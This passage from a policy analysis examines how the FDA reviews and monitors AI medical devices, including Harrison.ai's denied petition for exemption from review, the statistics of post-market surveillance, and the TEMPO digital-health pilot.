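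Missing public evidence therefore does not prove that nobody tested a device. Abulibdeh and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe "the absence of any pre-clearance evidence standard," because FDA's special controls for detection software, for example, require tests of the algorithm and evidence that it improves readers' performance. The three trials counted set out to measure whether the devices help patients, but the count does not establish that they do.

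The gap still matters to hospitals, which cannot see the confidential files that makers give FDA. A hospital usually cannot find out whether patients do better with a product. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not run the same search for devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI devices are unusual in this respect.

Other audits also found few prospective studies. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined clinical evaluation at the time of authorization in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of this kind covering 903 devices, in which 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomized. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of device applications reported a formal clinical trial,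 68.6% reported an analysis of past cases, and 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on the product's similarity to a predicate.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want makers to run trials after clearance with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. That would be too few patients for some devices. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, fewer than 2 women in every 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. A trial with 1,000 women in each group would likely record only one or two such cancers per group, too few to distinguish a good program from a bad one. For software that only sharpens a scan, the risk may be too low to justify an outcome trial of any size.

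### Whether evidence rises with autonomy

None of these figures separates assistive from autonomous devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their review, since they did not systematically record how autonomous each device was or how closely a physician supervised it.

Lyell and colleagues had sorted a much smaller group of devices by autonomy in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021). They found 49 machine-learning devices for clinicians that FDA had authorized by February 2020, and placed each at one of three levels:

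- **Assistive (23 devices):** The software and the clinician work on the same task. In breast screening, as Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* explains, both look for possible cancers.
- **Autonomous information (12 devices):** The software supplies a fact that the clinician uses, such as the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat.
- **Autonomous decision (14 devices):** The software makes a decision within a clinical task, such as which scan a radiologist should read first.

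The top level is broader than the American Medical Association's "autonomous" category. It includes IDx-DR as well as triage software such as ContaCT, although a radiologist still reads every scan that ContaCT analyzes and nobody has to read the photographs that IDx-DR clears. The evidence also differed, since ContaCT's maker tested it on 300 stored scans, while IDx-DR's maker enrolled 900 patients. Averaging the evidence across this level would hide what matters most to a patient with a negative result, which is whether a clinician also reads the images.

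Evidence also varies among products that diagnose without a physician. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* compared published studies of software that analyzes eye images. It found a randomized trial of IDx-DR, now sold in the United States as LumineticsCore, and studies of its use after sale. It found prospective studies of EyeArt and AEYE-DS but no evidence about their use after sale.

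Judging by individual authorizations, more autonomous devices seem to come with more evidence in some fields but not in others. Makers ran prospective trials of eye-screening devices that work without a physician's reading. UpDoc changes patients' insulin doses between visits, yet FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. Testing this pattern properly would require recording, for every device, what the clinician still checks and what study the maker submitted. Abulibdeh and colleagues' list of devices would be a good starting point.

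### Recalls, injury reports and accuracy in use

Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, examined 950 AI devices and linked 6% of them to a recall. Almost half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a 2.8 times higher chance of a recall for devices that FDA authorized without clinical validation.

That comparison does not prove that clinical validation prevents recalls, since a maker that skips clinical tests may also write worse software or train its users poorly. Recalls are a rough measure of harm. A maker may recall a product because of a labeling mistake or a software crash that hurt nobody, while software that misses one tumor in five may never be recalled because no one notices the errors.

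FDA's main source of reports about injuries and malfunctions is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The American College of Radiology (2026) told FDA that MAUDE is poorly suited to radiology AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually puts her own conclusion in the patient's report and moves on. She has little reason to stop and file a complaint. A shortage of complaints about an AI product is therefore weak evidence that it works well.

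Studies of accuracy in ordinary clinics can find problems that recalls and complaints miss. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which clinics adopted widely before there was good evidence that it helped patients. Fenton and colleagues (2007) then found that it increased false positives and the number of women called back for tests. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no gain in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection, and some radiologists found fewer cancers with it.

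This history supports both sides of the argument about review. The first such product, ImageChecker, had gone through premarket approval, so strict review did not prevent the disappointing results. But the evidence from clinics came years after hospitals had bought the software. The older programs used fixed rules about image features, and current ones may do better, as MASAI suggests.

A newer example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital sepsis alarm. In an independent test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. More than half of US hospitals had deployed it. The model does not appear to have gone through FDA authorization before that test, so its poor performance illustrates the risk of hospitals adopting software without FDA review and is not evidence that FDA's reviewers missed a fault.

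### Harrison.ai's case for monitoring instead of review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned FDA to let experienced companies skip some reviews. The petition covered the four radiology device types for triage, detection and diagnosis. It would let a company with one earlier clearance of a qualifying type sell further products without filing a new 510(k). FDA explained in its notice that the law treats such a petition as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days.

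In place of the 510(k), the company would accept new duties, which the American College of Radiology summarized:

- carry out a plan for monitoring the product after sale
- let hospitals export the software's results
- put the instructions for use inside the software
- sell only to sites that train their staff on the device and identify users who can interpret the images without it

The special controls would also stay in force. A maker of detection software would still have to show that radiologists do better with it, and FDA could still inspect the maker's records. The exemption would remove only FDA's check of the results before sale.

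Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that this step harms patients more than it protects them. It says the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. A chest X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait hours for a reading, and software that could have caught a collapsed lung cannot help the patient if the hospital cannot buy it.

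The number of possible findings makes the problem worse. Harrison.ai has nine FDA clearances that cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. It wants to offer software that looks for more than 100 findings at once, which is closer to how a radiologist reads an image. At the company's current ratio, 100 findings would take roughly 70 clearances.

Monitoring could also produce better evidence than the tests it would replace. In the audit of 691 devices, the median sample size was 300 among those that reported one. A device used at 50 hospitals could exceed that number in a morning, with current patients and the hospitals' own equipment. If FDA had good data of this kind, it might learn more about a device in its first month on sale than from the original application.

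### Why FDA refused

FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Its first objection was that one clearance does not show a company can be trusted with the next product. In the letter, as quoted by AuntMinnie, FDA wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind it. A company does not learn how to choose representative patients and a sound reference standard for breast cancer by doing so for brain bleeds.

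FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had paused its review to request more information on every 510(k) it later cleared under one of the product codes for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai interprets the same figure differently, arguing that if every applicant fails at first, FDA should reexamine its requirements. The company may be right that they are unclear or excessive. But the figure is still a serious problem for the petition, because an exempt maker would have started selling with those test results without FDA questioning them.

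The second objection was that the petition grouped together device types that, according to FDA, need different tests. A company with a clearance for detection software could have sold diagnosis software without review. Suppose a set of lung scans contains 100 nodules, 20 of which are cancer. A detection program that marks 95 of the nodules performs well. To test it, the maker needs whole scans, a record of where each nodule is and a count of false marks.

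A diagnosis program estimates how likely a nodule is to be cancer after a radiologist has picked it out. To test the program on 100 nodules, 20 of them malignant, its maker needs to know which ones were malignant, probably from biopsies, and whether the program gave them higher scores than the other 80. A program could find nearly every nodule and still score them no better than chance. A company's experience with testing detection is little evidence of whether it would test diagnosis properly.

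FDA's third objection matters most for clinical autonomy. When deciding whether to exempt a device type, the agency considers whether users would readily notice changes that make the device less safe or effective before those changes cause harm. Harrison.ai said that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. FDA answered that a radiologist often does not know a patient's true condition at the time. If software flags a mammogram, for example, the radiologist may need a biopsy to tell cancer from a false alarm.

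The experiments on automation bias support FDA's position here, since even very experienced radiologists often made errors when the software did. Having a radiologist in the loop lowers the risk from faulty software, but FDA can't rely on radiologists to detect when the software's performance has declined.

FDA also objected that each maker would judge its own product's risks and choose a monitoring plan based on them, and the agency would have no way to evaluate the plan. It suggested that companies use change control plans and talk to reviewers before filing. Harrison.ai replied that change control plans do not solve its main problem, which seems right. FDA's guidance generally excludes new diseases from these plans, so a company could not use one to expand a device from 13 findings to 100.

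### What the public comments proposed

Most of the 48 comments on the petition opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned that radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, whereas a conventional device might visibly break. It argued that monitoring after sale was too weak to replace review. The National Center for Health Research doubted that FDA could apply its exemption factors, because reporting is voluntary and often nobody knows whether a device has a history of problems.

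The American College of Radiology did not oppose the petition outright, but it set out ten recommendations in case FDA granted it. One would stop a company from using a clearance for flat chest X-rays to exempt software for three-dimensional CT scans. The group worried that companies might otherwise seek an easy clearance first, just to exempt harder products. It also pointed out that exempt products would have no public FDA 510(k) summaries, which are the main source of information about these devices for many buyers.

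Its members also asked who would do the monitoring. Radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for checking AI products. A large university hospital may have staff who can do it, but a small practice would mostly have to trust the maker. Moving the work from FDA to hospitals does not make it cheaper. The hospitals Harrison.ai most wants to help, those with the fewest radiologists, may be least able to do it.

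Some comments supported Harrison.ai's broader aim. The company highlights proposals that FDA accept tests of the algorithm alone in place of reader studies, give more weight to data from other countries, and count time saved by clinicians as a benefit. The American College of Radiology was open to replacing reader studies with algorithm tests if only fully qualified physicians use the software. This change would save makers a great deal of money, but an algorithm test cannot show whether even qualified readers catch the software's mistakes.

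Harrison.ai also suggested that FDA track cases in which a maker drops findings from a product to get it through review. According to the company, the agency tracks rejected and withdrawn applications but does not systematically track these cases. Such records would be useful because, if makers often drop findings, the approval figures understate how much review limits what hospitals can buy. FDA would also need to record the reasons, since the software may not have detected some of the dropped findings well.

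### How quickly monitoring could find a fault

Suppose a hospital uses the Mark version of the collapsed-lung program, which marks suspicious areas for a radiologist. The hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. A new X-ray machine then lowers the program's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Over the next three months, about 25 X-rays will show a collapsed lung, and the program will miss five of them instead of two or three.

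Suppose a program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, and a hospital found that it had missed five of 25 cases. The hospital couldn't be confident that anything had changed, because even at its old sensitivity the program would miss five or more of 25 about 10% of the time. If 40 similar hospitals had the same problem and pooled their results, the change would be obvious, because they would see about 200 misses among 1,000 cases instead of 100.

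This reasoning underlies the American College of Radiology's main demand, a mandatory national registry of results from every exempt device. The college already runs a registry called Assess-AI, so it would probably gain from such a rule, but the statistical argument holds whoever runs the registry. RSNA wanted both makers and users to report problems directly to FDA. It also asked for detailed version histories and continued access to old versions, so that hospitals could tell whether an update had caused a fault.

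Pooling hospitals' data does not help if the diagnoses they record as correct are wrong. A registry might compare the software's output with the radiologist's report and count the disagreements. If the software misses 20 collapsed lungs and the radiologist catches 12 of them, the registry will record 12 errors and count the other eight as correct results, because the radiologist and the software agreed. Radiologists who trust the software more will disagree with it less often, which will make it appear more accurate.

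When software reads images on its own, there may be no second opinion. Suppose a program issues final reports on 10,000 X-rays it classifies as normal, and a radiologist rechecks a random 5% of them, or 500. If a fault doubled the share of missed disease from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the recheck would find an average of one missed case instead of half a case, a difference the hospital could not distinguish from chance.

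Some treatment software is easier to monitor even though it is more autonomous. An insulin controller gets a new glucose reading every few minutes, so its maker can see the effect of each dose without asking a clinician. Ease of monitoring depends less on the software's autonomy than on whether each patient's true condition becomes known soon and independently of the software's output.

### The TEMPO pilot

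FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot now lets selected companies offer devices for uses FDA has not yet authorized, while collecting data on how patients do. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment program that rewards improvements in the health of patients with chronic conditions.

FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms. The company must be based in the United States, and the device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. It must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. The conditions fall into four groups:

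- early heart, kidney and metabolic problems, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, including diabetes
- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression and anxiety

FDA began accepting statements of interest on January 2, 2026, and expects to choose up to about ten companies in each group. It asks promising candidates for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly benefit patients. Candidates also propose performance goals, a plan for analyzing the results, regular reports on adverse events, and a date for filing a 510(k) or other application. In return, FDA may choose not to enforce the authorization requirement for use within ACCESS only.

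FDA may also relax its own rules on informed consent and ethics review for these devices. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* calls the pilot a possible "glidepath" to FDA approval, but not a guarantee.

FDA named the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot on July 22, 2026. By August 21, the pilot had four participants, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

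| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Tracks glucose and nutrition, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults with moderate depression or anxiety alongside therapy or medication |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent |
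| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians manage and adjust blood pressure medication |

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. Selection is therefore neither authorization nor a finding that the product works.

The four products leave very different amounts of work to a clinician. HypertensionOS supports a physician or nurse who manages the patient's drugs. Limbic's voice agent holds 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone, with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. TEMPO's eligibility rules require a clinician to supervise treatment but do not specify how much the software may do between checks. If a patient mentions suicide halfway through a call, the patient's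 safety depends on how soon another person finds out.

Makers can lower such risks by restricting who uses the product. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. That restriction works only if someone identifies these patients before they start and notices if a user's condition changes.

FDA gives up less oversight under TEMPO than it would have under Harrison.ai's petition. It chooses each company, sees some safety evidence first, limits where the company can distribute the device and expects an application later. Harrison.ai wanted a lasting exemption for any company that met its conditions. But ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that FDA has not defined how much evidence a company needs at the start or how long its enforcement discretion will last. The agency can withdraw that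 discretion if safety problems appear or a company misses its milestones.

The data may also be hard to interpret. People often join a program when their condition is worse than usual. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is normally about 150, and she enrolls after a reading of 165. Her next reading will probably be lower even if the device does nothing. ACCESS rewards improvement, so a company that is also a provider in the program has a financial reason to count that drop as a success. A comparison group would largely solve the problem, and FDA could ask for one when it discusses a company's analysis plan.

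### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

FDA's August 2026 question concerns generative AI devices, which are harder to test in advance than any device in the Harrison.ai petition. Some uncertainty will remain however long FDA waits, and real conversations will reveal failures that did not appear in prepared test cases.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby, called for change control plans, clear responsibility for manufacturers, and joint federal and state "sandboxes," in which companies could try products under supervision and relaxed rules. TEMPO already resembles a federal sandbox, so FDA could use its results to see whether companies report problems promptly and file their applications on time.

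The objections to the petition apply to chatbots too, and in one way more strongly. A patient who accepts wrong advice may never learn that it was wrong, and the maker will see no sign of the error in the conversation. To find such errors, the maker would have to follow up with a sample of patients or link their conversations to later medical records. FDA could make that follow-up a condition of sale, set a deadline for the results, and specify a level of error at which the maker must stop offering the product.

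Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward would be most reasonable for software whose mistakes appear quickly and do little lasting harm. A program that suggests exercises for back pain could probably go on sale with modest evidence, since patients will report exercises that hurt. A program that tells people with chest pain whether to go to the hospital needs strong evidence before sale, because monitoring would reveal a fatal mistake only after the patient had died.
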